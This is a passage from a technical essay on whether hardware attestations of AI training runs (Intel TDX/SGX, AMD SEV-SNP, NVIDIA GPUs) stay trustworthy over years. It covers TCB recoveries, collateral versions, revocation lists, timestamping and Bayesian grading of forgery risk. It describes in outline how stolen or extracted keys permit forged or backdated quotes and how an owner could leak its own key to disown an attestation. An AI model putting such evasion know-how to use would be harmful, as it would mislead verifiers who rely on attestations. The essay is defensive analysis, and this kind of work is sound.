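The protection doesn't cover earlier dates. A thief with the old key can still backdate quotes to December 2025, because the old level was correct then. Newer firmware can also still obtain the old key if the machine key follows the same pattern as the storage keys. This appears to be how a patched machine works before it downloads its new certificate, since it continues to produce quotes at its old level. That is harmless in ordinary use, because the machine only understates how well patched it is, but it is useful to someone who wants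 to backdate a quote.

New keys also don't protect against TEE.fail, which no microcode update can stop. An owner who has extracted one key can extract its replacement after the next TCB recovery.

The TDX module is outside this scheme. Its version isn't among the numbers in the machine's certificate, and Intel doesn't require operators to register again when only the module has changed. So a machine that moved from an old module to the one required by TCB-R 21 could keep using the same machine key. Quotes produced with the old module and the new one differ only in the module version they contain, which the processor supplies. A verifier can rely on that number only if nobody has stolen the key.

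### AMD's versioned chip key and NVIDIA's reference values

Each manufacturer has its own approach to attestation (Christer and Rezabek, 2024), and the differences extend to updates. AMD's equivalent of the machine key is the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). The security processor derives it from secrets in the chip and from the versions of its boot loader, its firmware and the microcode, so, as on Intel, old firmware can't sign as a newer version. AMD issues a separate certificate for each combination of versions.

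An owner can install new AMD firmware provisionally and return to the old version if something goes wrong, until they commit the new one. After that, the chip blocks any version older than the committed one. The attestation report includes the committed version, so a verifier can see how far back the firmware could have been rolled.

AMD also lets the host set the "reported" version to one older than the installed version, and the chip then signs with the older version's key. Cloud providers can use this to keep reports uniform across a fleet during an update. A separate field in the report gives the version actually running. A verifier who checks only the reported version could mistake a report made in 2027 for one made in 2025, so it is worth reading all the version fields in an archived report.

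For AMD reports, each verifier writes the minimum versions from AMD's security notices into its own policy, because AMD has no signed list comparable to TCB Info and no graded statuses. The verdict on an old report changes when the verifier edits that policy, which may happen a day after the notice or never. Two auditors may disagree about an AMD report, as they may about an Intel quote, but with AMD there is no default setting to resolve the disagreement.

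For each release of the GPU's driver and firmware, NVIDIA publishes a signed file of reference values, which are the measurements a correct copy should produce. The verifier finds the files for the versions named in the GPU's report and compares the measurements. A match shows that the driver is a genuine release, but not that it is recent. A driver with a known flaw still matches its own reference values, so the verifier needs a separate minimum-version rule unless NVIDIA has revoked the old file's certificate.

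A new driver release therefore changes nothing by itself for the example attestation. The GPU's December 2025 report will still match the reference values for the driver used then, as long as the reference files are available and their certificates are valid. To learn about flaws found since then, a reader has to check NVIDIA's security notices for that driver.

### Two lists at once

When Intel discloses a flaw, it releases the new TCB Info the same day, but only to verifiers who set the "update" parameter to "early". All others get the default "standard" version, which changes 12 months later, so a verifier who doesn't know about the parameter is using requirements that are at least a year old.

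| Recovery | Early collateral changes | Standard (default) collateral changes |
|---|---|---|
| TCB-R 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| TCB-R 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| TCB-R 21 (TDX only) | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

The gap used to be much shorter, about six to eight weeks in Intel's older guidance. Beekman (2025) writes in *Act now*, a post for the security company Fortanix, that the change came in 2024, when Intel kept the old data valid for up to six months after the March recovery and for 12 months after the November recovery.

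Intel signs both versions with the same chain of keys, and both have a recent issue date, so neither looks stale. To tell them apart, a verifier has to read the TCB evaluation data number, a counter that goes up by one with every recovery. Collateral with the number 20 reflects every recovery up to TCB-R 20.

TCB Info already included the number in 2022, but a verifier who received a file numbered 18 had no signed statement from Intel that 19 and 20 existed. In a cloud, the operator often supplies the collateral along with the quote, so one that was behind on patches could supply the file that made its machines look best. Fortanix raised this with Intel in September 2024, and Intel began publishing a signed list of current numbers in April 2025. Beekman advises every verifier to compare the number in its TCB Info with that list.

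A verifier can also request TCB Info for any number from the current standard one to the current early one. Intel's service returns a "not found" error for higher numbers and "Gone" for lower ones. On 1 December 2025, a verifier could choose among 18, 19 and 20. A year later, 18 and 19 are gone, and 20 will follow once 21 becomes the default in February 2027. After that, repeating a check that an auditor ran in December 2025 will require a saved copy of the TCB Info used.

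### The argument about grace periods

Intel delays the status change to give operators time to patch their machines. Without the delay, services that require "UpToDate" would stop working on every unpatched server on the day of disclosure. Intel notes that cloud providers need time to update a whole fleet, and that their customers may then have to change their own software. In the early days of SGX, the attesting machines were often anonymous consumer PCs, which the service relying on them could not update.

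Intel also found that some software vendors wanted a longer period and some wanted none. Its present system leaves the decision to the verifier, who can request early data, delay loading new data for up to about 30 days, or tell the verification library to accept expired data.

The argument against the delay is that disclosure also tells attackers about the flaw. Beekman points out that a year is long by the usual standards of patching. Throughout that year, an operator can leave a published flaw open while customers who use the default data see "UpToDate". Beekman's employer sells verification that catches this, but the complaint is correct according to Intel's own dates. A verifier who knows about the parameter can avoid the problem by requesting early data. The danger is mainly to those who don't know about it, who likely include a hospital that checks one training attestation every few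 years.

Trust Authority's documentation gives examples of policies in between. One accepts a machine if its status is good or if its TCB level is dated within the last seven months. If the example machine's level had the date of TCB-R 20, this policy would have accepted its quote until 12 March 2026, about a month after TCB-R 21. Another policy ignores the overall status and rejects only machines to which particular advisories apply.

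The argument for a grace period mostly doesn't apply to a finished training run. A grace period is meant to keep services going while operators patch, and no service stops when a hospital marks an archived quote as out of date. The hospital can therefore use the early data from the first day. But it should expect honest companies' runs to be marked out of date quickly, since even a fully patched run will be out of date after the next recovery that affects its processor.

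### The example run, date by date

Suppose the example machine has a 4th-generation Xeon Scalable processor and ran version 1.5.20 of the TDX module on 1 December 2025. For this processor, TCB-R 20 required new microcode in the BIOS and version 1.5.16 or later of the module, and the machine had both. TCB-R 21 requires version 1.5.24 or later, so the machine's module was too old.

The early number on the day of the run was 20. The default was 18, since Intel introduced that number on 12 November 2024 and the 12 months had just passed. The same quote then gets these results:

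| Date of the check | Early collateral | Default collateral |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2025 | Number 20: UpToDate | Number 18: UpToDate |
| 11 February 2026 | Number 21: OutOfDate | Number 18: UpToDate |
| 5 December 2026 | Number 21 or higher: OutOfDate | Number 20: UpToDate |
| 11 February 2027 | Number 21 or higher: OutOfDate | Number 21 or higher: OutOfDate |

The two columns agree in December 2025 because Intel hadn't yet disclosed the flaws in the module. They differ for exactly a year from 10 February 2026, then agree on the opposite result. Nothing the company did in that time caused the change. Intel's data doesn't settle which result should count for a run that finished before the disclosure.

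In the default column, a company that skipped the updates of August 2025 can look the same as one that installed them. A competitor with the same kind of server might have skipped them and attested its own training run on 1 December. The flaws it had left open were public by then, so it could have exploited one of them in its own run by following the published description. Its quote would have been out of date from the start with the early data, but with the default data it would have been "UpToDate", like the quote from the fully patched machine, and stayed so until 12 August 2026. An "UpToDate" verdict from December 2025 is therefore much stronger evidence if it came with the number 20 than with the number 18.

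The early result for December 2026 includes "or higher" because Intel has announced another recovery. As of June 2026, TCB-R 21 was the latest on its list. In an advisory published on 11 August about a data leak on Xeon 6 processors with TDX, Intel (2026) says that a TCB recovery is planned. This wording doesn't show whether the recovery has since taken place, because Intel left a similar promise in its notice for one of the flaws in TCB-R 20 after that recovery had begun. A new number wouldn't make the example quote pass, because Intel raises its required versions while those in the quote stay fixed.

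On the same day in August, Intel disclosed flaws in the TDX module that affect every version up to 1.5.28 on 4th- and 5th-generation Xeons and up to 2.0.16 on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. Those ranges include 1.5.24 and 2.0.14, the versions that TCB-R 21 required. An operator who did exactly what Intel asked in February was therefore running a module with publicly known flaws by August, and would still get "UpToDate" from any collateral numbered 21.

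### When Intel stops servicing the processor

Even a quote from a machine with no known flaw will eventually lose its good status. Intel ends support for a processor in two stages. At the first, Intel stops general updates but may offer extended servicing for a fee. From the next TCB recovery on, TCB Info for that processor contains the code INTEL-DOC-10000. At the second stage, called the end of servicing lifetime, Intel stops examining the processor for vulnerabilities.

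The code for the second stage, INTEL-DOC-10001, also appears at the first recovery after the date. Intel says that from then on, a platform with this code gets no positive attestation result. This applies to the newest data, and verifiers who use the default will see the change 12 months later if the usual delay holds.

This is sensible for a live server, because nobody is looking for flaws in the processor any more, so nobody can vouch that it is safe to send it secrets. The change carries almost no information about a training run that ended years before. Suppose Intel stops servicing the example machine's processor in the 2030s. A quote made on it under the most recent module, with every fix Intel ever released, would lose its good status at the next recovery because Intel's obligation had ended. Anyone who reads only the status would confuse this with the discovery of a serious flaw.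 Intel lists the code in the same field as the security advisories, so a reader can tell the two apart by checking that field.

A lack of new advisories is modest evidence that a processor is still secure, but only until Intel stops servicing it. After that, Intel may not evaluate whether a newly discovered flaw affects the processor. A hospital that relies on an attestation for ten years would have to follow independent research once servicing ends.

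### Stored verdicts

Under the passport model, the reader of a training attestation sees a verdict, not the quote. Trust Authority, for instance, returns a signed token with the status, the date of the TCB level and the relevant advisories, and it applies a new TCB recovery as soon as Intel publishes it. A token issued for the example quote on 1 December 2025 would permanently show the status "UpToDate", while one issued for the same quote on 11 February 2026 would show "OutOfDate". An entry in an audit firm's log or a line in a compliance report likewise records a result based on the collateral in use at the time, often without identifying that collateral.

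The company can therefore still present the first token in 2030, and the token will still be accurate about December 2025, but a reader who takes it as a current judgement will be misled. To interpret it, the reader needs to know at least when the verifier ran the check and which evaluation number it used. Many verifiers will have recorded only the status.

Anyone with the quote, the machine's certificate and the complete collateral from the day of the original check can run that check again. Intel's library has an option to accept expired collateral, so the verifier needs no special software. The certificate belongs in the archive because Intel's service can refuse to issue one for versions below its supported minimum.

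Recording the evaluation number is not a substitute for keeping the file. *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, by Scott_R_Intel, explains that Intel discovered a mistake after TCB-R 19: its data required a BIOS update for some SGX processors when loading new microcode from the operating system should have been enough. Intel planned to correct the data in August under the same number, 19. A machine that had only loaded the microcode from the operating system could therefore get a worse result in July than in September from collateral with the same number, and only a copy of the July file would show why.

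## What does revoking an attestation key achieve?

When an attestation key is stolen, the vendor revokes its certificate. Verifiers should then reject every quote that depends on that certificate, whatever security versions the quote contains. Raising the required security version does not stop a thief who has the key of a fully patched machine, because quotes forged with that key pass the version check.

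A TCB recovery affects every machine below a certain software level. The owner can regain a good status by installing the fix, and a verifier can choose to accept an "OutOfDate" machine anyway. A revocation affects one certificate and leads to outright rejection, which no patch can reverse. Some writers call both "revocation". *Attestable Audit* (2026), which proposes a way to attest properties of private software without disclosing it, describes the vendor as "revoking" a TCB version during a TCB recovery. Certificates issued under that version then fail, and their owner has to rerun the computation on a repaired machine. In Intel's system, a TCB recovery would not put any certificate on a revocation list. The old quote would get a worse status, which the verifier could still accept.

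### What is on the list, and how verifiers get it

Two lower authorities under Intel's root certificate, the Processor CA and the Platform CA, issue the certificates for machine keys. According to Intel's documentation for its certification service, they also issue the lists of revoked machine certificates. The root has its own list. The issuer signs each revocation list, which contains the issuer's name, the date of issue, the date the next list is due, and the serial number and revocation date of each revoked certificate. The sample root list in Intel's setup guide dates from April 2023, with the next list due a year later, and has no entries.

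The attestation key, which signs the quotes, isn't on any of these lists. But revoking the machine key's certificate invalidates every attestation key that the machine key certifies. This matters after an attack like TEE.fail, because an attacker who has the machine key can certify any number of new attestation keys.

One machine can have several certificates, because Intel issues one for each TCB level. If Intel revoked only the newest certificate, a thief who can compute the machine's keys for older levels could use one of those instead. To stop the thief, Intel would have to revoke all of the machine's certificates.

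Intel requires verifiers in production to cache collateral rather than request it each time they check a quote, so a verifier can follow the rules and still be using a revocation list that is almost 30 days old. A revocation still spreads much faster than a new version requirement, because the revocation list has no "standard" edition that lags a year behind.

AMD publishes a revocation list for each product line through the same service that supplies its certificates. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, counts checking this list among a verifier's duties and notes that the documentation for verification tools doesn't always state these duties. AMD's certificates normally identify the chip. Some cloud providers prefer not to reveal which chip a customer is using, so AMD also offers a key that the provider loads onto the machine, with a certificate that has no chip identifier.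 If a provider loads the same key onto many machines, revoking it would make verifiers reject the reports from all of them.

NVIDIA runs an online status service for its certificates. The verifier sends a certificate's serial number and gets a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The verifier can add a nonce to the request so that nobody can pass off an old answer as current. Each answer covers one certificate at one moment, so anyone who wants to show later that the example run's GPU certificate was good on 1 December 2025 has to keep the answer from that day.

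### The TEE.fail forging service

The TEE.fail researchers set up a public bot that signed fake attestations with a genuine key on request. In its first announcement, on 28 October 2025, Intel repeated that physical attacks were out of scope and didn't mention revocation, but it updated its revocation lists less than two weeks later.

In a forum notice, Intel asked everyone who verifies SGX or TDX quotes to make sure their revocation list was dated after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November. Quotes from the bot should fail verification against the new list. Intel warned that the researchers' sample verification tool would still accept them because it came with a saved copy of the older list.

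The forged quotes had not changed, and Intel had signed both lists. A verifier who downloaded the old list on the morning of 9 November could use it until it expired on 9 December. On 1 December, when the example run ended, that verifier would still have accepted the bot's forgeries while following Intel's caching rules.

A verifier normally rejects an expired revocation list, but anyone repeating an old check has to turn on the option to accept expired collateral. A forged quote archived with a list from October 2025 will then verify for as long as the cryptography holds. A forger could put this package together in 2030, because the old list is public. An archived list can show what a verifier would have seen on a given day, but the reader needs a current list from Intel to learn whether Intel has revoked the certificate since.

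Even the current list may not be enough after some years, because the general internet standard for revocation lists allows issuers to drop expired certificates. The sample machine certificate in Intel's documentation is valid for seven years, from July 2020 to July 2027. If Intel drops expired certificates, one that it revoked in 2027 and that expired in 2032 could be missing from the list in 2035. A reader who accepted the expired certificate and checked only the newest list would not learn that it had been revoked. To prevent this, someone has to save the lists from around the time the certificate expires.

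### Thefts that nobody reports

Intel could act against the bot because its operators wanted people to know about it. Anyone could request a forged quote and see which machine certificate it depended on. A company that steals the key from its own server to forge one training attestation has a strong reason to keep the theft secret, so Intel won't know to revoke that server's certificate.

Intel would also struggle to notice such a theft itself. A forger can sign quotes without contacting Intel, and verifiers usually check them on their own computers with cached data. In its notice, Intel asks anyone who suspects misuse of a genuine key to report it to its security team. But a single forged quote with plausible contents gives a verifier little reason for suspicion. A verifier might become suspicious after seeing two quotes that can't both be true, or a quote from a server that the owner had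 already scrapped. If a certificate isn't on the revocation list, that therefore shows only that Intel hasn't revoked it. It is weak evidence that nobody has stolen the key, especially when the machine's owner is the likely thief.

Some proposals avoid waiting for the vendor to revoke a key. Chuang and colleagues suggest letting users accept only specific processors they know are in secure places. A key stolen from any other processor would then be useless, even if nobody had discovered the theft. *TEE Anchor* (2026) presents a tool along these lines for Intel, AMD and Arm processors. An organisation reads a chip's identifier and issues its own certificate for that chip. A verifier later checks that the identifier in the vendor's certificate or report matches the one in the organisation's certificate, and can also check the organisation's own revocation list.

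An audit firm could use this to endorse the servers it had inspected and withdraw the endorsement if it found signs of tampering, without having to convince Intel that a key had leaked. This would improve training attestations, because the firm may know far more about the server room than Intel does. A key stolen from an endorsed server would still be trusted until somebody noticed the theft, and the firm can't go back and inspect the servers during a run that is already over.

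### Forgeries with no stolen key

DDRop and Mior make the processor sign a false measurement with its own key, so there is no leaked key to revoke. Keysight (2025) draws a similar contrast between two earlier physical attacks. WireTap extracts the key that signs quotes, which lets the attacker forge a signature for any enclave, while Battering RAM uses access to an AMD virtual machine's memory to falsify its attestation.

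If a vendor caught an owner doing this, it could revoke that machine's certificate as a penalty. But it would have to identify the machine without a stolen key in circulation to trace. Revoking the certificates of every machine vulnerable to the attack would also make verifiers reject all the honest quotes from that product line.

Revocation is even less effective against a GPU report borrowed from another machine. Revoking that GPU's certificate could harm an innocent owner, and the forger could borrow a report from a different GPU the next day.

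### Secrets that can't be replaced

A vendor can replace a stolen key only if the secret it was derived from is still safe. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) showed that on one generation of AMD processors, someone who obtains the secret fixed in the chip can compute its signing keys for every firmware version. New firmware gives the chip a new key, but the thief can compute that one too. AMD would have to reject the chip at every version, including versions it hasn't released yet. An older AMD design had a single unchanging key, which a firmware update couldn't replace. In April 2026, AMD told Shen and Qin that it didn't think any action was necessary, because the attack depended on a flaw it had already disclosed.

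A leak can also involve a key that isn't tied to one machine. On 31 March 2026, a researcher affiliated with the security company Positive Technologies claimed to have extracted a "Global Wrapping Key" from Intel's Gemini Lake, a low-cost PC processor. This key decrypts the SGX key of an individual device. Intel (2026) replied that the work extended earlier research on machines without the latest protections, and that TDX was not affected. It announced no revocations, but planned to link the affected platform to an updated security advisory in its attestation service. Intel uses the same kind of measure in a TCB recovery. It makes sense here because revoking individual certificates is of little use when nobody knows which devices an attacker has reached.

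### Getting a machine back into service

Intel servers have more options for recovery than the AMD chips Shen and Qin studied. Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2025) explain in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* that a server with several processors needs keys that all of them can use. The processors generate these platform keys at random when someone first sets up the server, and each processor stores a copy encrypted under its own fixed key. Intel derives the machine key's certificate from the platform keys. The platform keys can be deleted and replaced, and the server can then be registered again. According to Intel's guide, registration is necessary after an "SGX Factory Reset".

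TEE.fail extracted a machine key but not the secrets fixed in the processors, so a factory reset should give the server a new machine key that the attacker doesn't have. The stolen key would still pass verification until Intel revoked its certificate. Restoring trust would require the reset, the revocation and some assurance that nobody could repeat the attack on the new key.

Intel may not accept the server back, though. Its registration service accepts only platforms that Intel considers genuine and "non-revoked", and it has an error code for a revoked processor. Intel didn't say in either of its TEE.fail notices whether revoking a machine's certificate also bars its processors from registering again. If Intel lets the server register, a dishonest owner can extract the new key in the same way and forge quotes under a clean certificate. Refusing would leave someone who bought the processor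 second-hand, knowing nothing of the theft, with a chip that can't attest.

In November 2025, a customer named Elod posted *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK* on Intel's forum, asking which recovery methods Intel officially supports after a machine key (PCK) is stolen, what the steps are and how long they take. Elod pointed out that an attacker could steal the key months or years before a buyer installs the processor and use it later, and asked whether Intel's procedures, combined with a physical inspection and a locked enclosure, would rule that out. The thread had no replies as of 29 November 2025. Based on the design Johnson and colleagues describe, a reset followed by sealing the server looks like a sensible answer for a second-hand processor, but only Intel can say whether it would certify the result.

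### Honest quotes on a revoked machine

Suppose that the company in the example rented its server from a cloud provider and that the attestation of 1 December 2025 was true. In March 2027 a technician steals the machine's key and starts selling forged quotes. A buyer reports it, and Intel revokes the machine's certificates, including the one behind the example quote. The hospital checks its records in May:

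| What the hospital checks | Result in May 2027 |
|---|---|
| The quote, with all the collateral saved on 1 December 2025 | Passes, if the verifier accepts expired collateral |
| The quote, with Intel's current revocation list | Rejected |
| An audit firm's signed finding from December 2025 | The signature is still valid and the finding is still "UpToDate" |
| The GPU's report | Unaffected, but it contains nothing about the dataset or the weights |

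The theft took place 15 months after the training run, but a verifier that only checks whether the certificate's serial number is on the list rejects the honest quote along with the technician's forgeries. It also rejects quotes from every other customer who attested a training run on that server under the revoked certificates. None of them can prevent this, and some may not find out until a reader tells them that their attestation has failed.

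Revocation also gives a company a reason to leak its own key if it comes to regret an attestation, for instance because a court has ruled that the dataset named in it was unlawful. If the company owns the server, it could extract the key, publish it anonymously and wait for Intel to revoke the certificate. The attestation would then fail the standard check, and the company could argue that anyone might have forged it.

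The provider might be able to reset the server and obtain a new certificate, but this wouldn't help the company, because the December 2025 quote depends on the old machine key. The new certificate covers only quotes made under the new key.

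## Should an old attestation be judged by what was known then or by what is known now?

If a technician steals a server's key in 2027, a verifier with a current revocation list will reject a genuine quote that the server signed in 2025. But a verifier who relies only on data saved in 2025 will accept a quote that the server's owner forged that year. Which mistake matters more depends on what the reader wants to find out.

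Suppose a regulator asks whether the hospital was careless when it bought the model in January 2026. The regulator should go by what the hospital could have known at the time. The quote had passed every check, and the flaw that lets a host take over a TDX virtual machine wasn't public until 10 February. But if the hospital asks in 2028 whether its model really came from the licensed dataset, it has no reason to ignore what people have learned since, because the flaw was already in the module on 1 December 2025.

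"Known then" is also ambiguous about who knew. Google's reviewers worked between April and September 2025, so they and Intel probably knew about the flaw when the run took place, but the hospital didn't. A company that wanted to cheat might have found it independently.

The general internet standard for certificates, *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008), leaves the choice open. Its procedure checks a certificate against the current date. Software may also check it as of a past date but doesn't have to, and the standard has no mechanism for checking a certificate as of a date outside its validity period.

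There are three main positions on how to treat an old attestation when the reader wants to know whether the company's claim is true. The first is to void the attestation and repeat the run. The second is to keep it if a trusted log dates it before the compromise. The third is to grade it by the type of flaw and by who held the machine.

### Void it and repeat the run

Takuma Imamura's *Attestable Audit* applies the strictest rule to certificates about source code. An enclave runs an audit tool on a private program and signs the program's hash together with the tool's findings. The owner presents the same certificate every time it deploys the program, so the certificate isn't meant to be fresh and contains no nonce. The certificate can be relied on only while the TCB behind it is still trustworthy, so the owner has to repeat the audit after a TCB recovery.

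The rule is easy to apply because nobody has to guess when an attacker first used the flaw, or whether a particular owner could have used it. The new certificate also contains current version numbers, so an ordinary verifier will accept it. Many audits take little computation to rerun. Imamura's prototype, for example, runs a syntax check and a security scanner on a Python script.

Training is much more expensive to repeat. If each of Intel's twice-yearly TCB recoveries affected the example processor, the company would have to train its model about twenty times to keep the attestation valid for ten years.

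The repeated run may also produce a different model, because training seldom gives identical weights unless the company prepared for it. The new attestation would then describe a model that the hospital doesn't use, leaving its original question about the model it does use unanswered. Imamura describes a milder version of this problem for compiled software. The owner has to replace the old program if the rebuilt one has a new hash, but a reproducible build gives the same program, so only the certificate changes.

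Finally, the rule assumes that a repaired machine exists. TEE.fail has no patch, so a company that could forge the first quote on its own server can forge another after the rerun. The new quote would have a better status but be no more credible.

### Keep what an outside clock dates before the compromise

People who archive signed documents have dealt with a similar problem for decades. If someone signs a contract in March and loses the signing key in June, the signature is still genuine. But it is hard to prove that the signature dates from March, because whoever found the key could backdate a forgery.

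Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, give the usual solution. Soon after signing, within minutes or hours, the signer sends a hash of the signature to a timestamping authority. The authority adds the time, signs the result and returns it as a token, without seeing the document. Years later, a reader does the following:

1. Check that the token is valid and belongs to this signature.
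2. Check that the token's time falls within the validity period of the signer's certificate.
3. If the issuer has revoked the certificate, check that it did so after the token's time.

A signature can count as valid even though its certificate is now on a revocation list. To decide whether it does, the reader combines what is known now about the revocation, which may have happened long after the signing, with evidence of when the signature existed.

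*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) applies the same idea to records of what AI agents do. In its protocol, Sello, each service that an agent calls signs a receipt and publishes it, encrypted, in a public log. If the service's key is later revoked, readers accept the receipts that the log recorded before the revocation time and reject the rest. They ignore the time written inside the receipt, because someone who stole the key could set it to any time.

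Google's Chrome browser has been doing something close to tying revocation to a log's own time, although Figuera believes that no existing log-based system does this. According to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025), Chrome would stop trusting website certificates from two authorities, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, if the certificates' earliest log timestamp was later than 31 July 2025, while those logged by then would continue to work.

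In the example, the company would send a hash of its quote to a log or timestamping authority on 1 December 2025, which costs almost nothing. If Intel revokes the machine's certificate in 2027 because of a theft that year, the quote can still be accepted, as can those of other honest customers who logged theirs. A forger who backdates a quote to 2025 will have no log entry from that year. The company also can't disown an attestation by leaking its own key later, because the log entry predates the leak.

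### Does the clock work?

A date inside the quote is only as trustworthy as the quote, so the date has to come from a clock outside the enclave, which can also fail. If a timestamping authority's key leaks, Adams and colleagues advise readers to distrust every token signed with it, including those dated years before the leak, because the thief can backdate new ones. As precautions, they suggest that the authority keep an audit trail of all the tokens it issues, to tell genuine tokens from backdated ones, or that the signer get tokens from two authorities. If the authority merely retires a key, it revokes the certificate and gives a reason other than key compromise, and its earlier tokens stay valid.

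Ten years is a long time for any cryptographic signature, but archives often plan for longer. *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007) is meant for documents that must be kept for 30 years or more, and its solution is to renew timestamps. Before an old timestamp's certificate expires or its algorithm becomes weak, the archive obtains a new timestamp that covers the old one. One new timestamp can cover many files if the archive combines their hashes into a tree and timestamps only the hash at the top. If the hash function is becoming weak, the archive must rehash the original files with a stronger one. Somebody would have to do this for a training attestation too, but the methods are old and well understood.

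A company that was able to forge quotes in December 2025 could also have logged the hashes of five, each naming a different dataset, and revealed whichever one was convenient in 2028. The hashes look random, so nobody would notice the other four. Figuera points out that a proof of inclusion shows that an entry is in the log, but not that the log returned every matching entry. The log's operator could sign a statement that the results are complete, or readers could download the whole log and search it themselves. For training runs, either remedy would help only if the entries identified the company and the run, so that readers knew which ones belonged together.

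### Was the quote still genuine when the clock started?

The cut-off rule works only if nobody could have forged the quote by the day it was logged. Readers rarely know when forgery became possible, so they use the day the vendor acted instead.

Figuera acknowledges that this leaves a gap, because a thief can forge receipts between the theft and the revocation, and these will pass. The TEE.fail forging service is a real example, though the gap was short. Someone who got a forged quote from it on 1 November 2025 and logged it the same day would have a log entry that predates Intel's revocation by eight days.

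Cooper describes an optional "invalidity date" in certificate revocation lists, the date on which the issuer knows or suspects that the key was compromised. It may be earlier than the revocation date, and the standard strongly encourages issuers to provide it if they can. A vendor that knew when researchers had extracted a key could use this field to reject forgeries made between the extraction and the revocation. But the vendor can only enter what it knows, and it will know very little about a theft that the owner kept secret.

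Document signing deals with the late discovery of a stolen key by relying on the signer to report it. The rules for a signature can give the signer a set period to do so, and Adams and colleagues note that a signature may not be final until that period ends. The signer normally has a good reason to report the theft, because the thief could sign contracts in the signer's name. But a company that extracts a key from its own server to lie about its training has a strong reason not to report it.

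The cut-off rule works less well for a firmware flaw than for a stolen key, because there may be no theft to set the date and the rule doesn't specify another. If the reader uses the release date of the first TDX module version with the takeover flaw, almost every quote made with that version is void, including the honest ones. If the reader uses the date of Intel's advisory, the example quote remains valid, but so does a quote that a competitor forged a week earlier using the same flaw.

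Google had lost confidence in the two authorities after a pattern of compliance failures and broken commitments, but it wasn't accusing them of issuing false certificates, so it could set a cut-off date for Chrome. It announced the change on 30 May, two months ahead, and noted that website operators could still get new certificates from the two authorities before the deadline. The older certificates would also expire within about a year. If Intel announced a future cut-off for a flaw that allows forgery, dishonest owners could forge quotes and log them before the cut-off.

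A log entry from 1 December 2025 rules out forgeries made after that day, but not one made on the day itself. A company that planned to deceive the hospital from the start would have made its forgery then.

### How much does a forgeable quote tell the reader?

The third position is to ask how easily a dishonest company could have obtained this particular quote. This can be put in numbers with Bayes' rule. Let c be the chance, before anyone looks at the quote, that the company cheated. Let f be the chance that a cheating company would be able to present a quote like this one. If honest companies can always present one, then:

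P(cheated, given the quote) = c·f / (c·f + 1 − c)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one company in twenty cheats, so c is 5%. If a cheat could forge a quote only once in a million tries, a company that produces a quote has about a 1 in 19 million chance of being a cheat. If half of all cheats could forge one, the chance is 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.95), or about 2.6%. The hospital started at 5%, so in this second case it has learned very little from the quote, even though the signature is as valid as in the first.

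| Circumstances (all figures invented) | Chance that a cheat could present the quote (f) | Chance that the company cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has a practical way to forge | 1 in a million | 1 in 19 million |
| Rented cloud machine, quote logged the same day | 1 in 100 | 0.05% |
| Company's own server, attack known only to a few specialists, quote logged the same day | 1 in 20 | 0.26% |
| Company's own server, attack public and cheap | 1 in 2 | 2.6% |
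| Quote discarded | Certain | 5% |

The last row corresponds to voiding the attestation. Ignoring a quote means assuming that every cheat could have presented it, which puts the reader back at 5%. The figure shouldn't go any higher, because an attestation that fails due to a flaw in Intel's firmware isn't evidence that the company lied, though someone who sees a red "OutOfDate" may take it that way.

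The cut-off rule simplifies differently, treating f as almost zero for quotes logged before the chosen date and as 1 for all others. That is reasonable if forgery was impossible before the date and easy afterwards, as when a thief steals a well-guarded key on a known day. If the flaw existed all along, the rule greatly overstates what the log entry is worth.

Logging lowers f because it excludes cheats who learned to forge only later. Suppose half of all cheats could forge a quote by 2028, but only one in twenty could on the day of the run. The chance of cheating is then 0.26% with a log entry from that day and 2.6% without one. The benefit depends on the attack's history. TEE.fail had been public for about five weeks when the example run ended. If the company owned its server, f may already have been high that day, in which case logging would not have reduced it much. For a run that ended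 in December 2024, before the cheap method was public, the same log entry would lower f much more.

f also depends on the type of flaw. A leak doesn't change f unless it exposes a secret that the attestation relied on. The takeover flaw raises f for anyone who controls the hypervisor, and a physical attack raises it for anyone who can open the server, so the reader has to know who held the machine.

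One objection to grading is that f is a guess. Two auditors may guess differently, and a company can't tell in advance how a future reader will treat its attestation. Voiding and cut-off dates at least give everyone the same answer. The result also depends heavily on the starting figure. If the hospital already had reason to put the chance that the company cheated at 30%, that chance would still be almost 18% after it saw the quote that half of all cheats could forge.

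But a reader doesn't need precise figures. The hospital needs to know whether forgery was nearly impossible or fairly easy, not whether the odds were one in ten thousand or one in a million, and the details of the attack and the ownership of the server usually settle that. Regulators who want consistent results could publish ratings for each flaw and type of owner. Grading seems the best of the three positions for a finished training run, because the other two ignore evidence that the reader often has. A log entry is still worth getting, because without one, even a low estimate of the chance of forgery on the day of the run doesn't rule out a forgery made years later.

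### Neutral hosting

A reader can also lower f with evidence from outside the quote, without anyone repeating the run. The most useful evidence is probably that someone else had possession of the machine.

Imamura argues that a party with a reason to cheat shouldn't have physical access to the hardware, even though the standard threat model would allow it. The host should be a neutral third party with nothing to gain from forging certificates for the company or stealing its secrets. Cloud providers are natural candidates, and they often don't disclose where their data centres are, so the company would have trouble finding its server.

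Which attacks the company could have carried out depends heavily on what it rented. In a managed service, the provider runs the hypervisor and the company gets only a virtual machine, so it can't exploit the takeover flaw in the TDX module or carry out Mior, which both require control of the hypervisor. If the company rented a whole "bare-metal" server, it may have installed its own hypervisor, and could then have exploited the takeover flaw without physical access to the hardware.

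A cloud provider may not be neutral. It may own shares in the company whose model it hosts, or train its own models in the same buildings. Concern for its reputation still gives such a provider a reason to be honest, but it isn't disinterested. Even when the host is neutral, a quote from it is only as trustworthy as the evidence that the run took place there, which an ordinary quote doesn't contain.

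### Proof that the machine was in a known data centre

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) presents Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), a design that supplies this evidence. DCEA uses the server's TPM, the component that signs statements about how the machine started. The cloud provider issues the TPM's certificate, so the certificate identifies the machine as one of the provider's.

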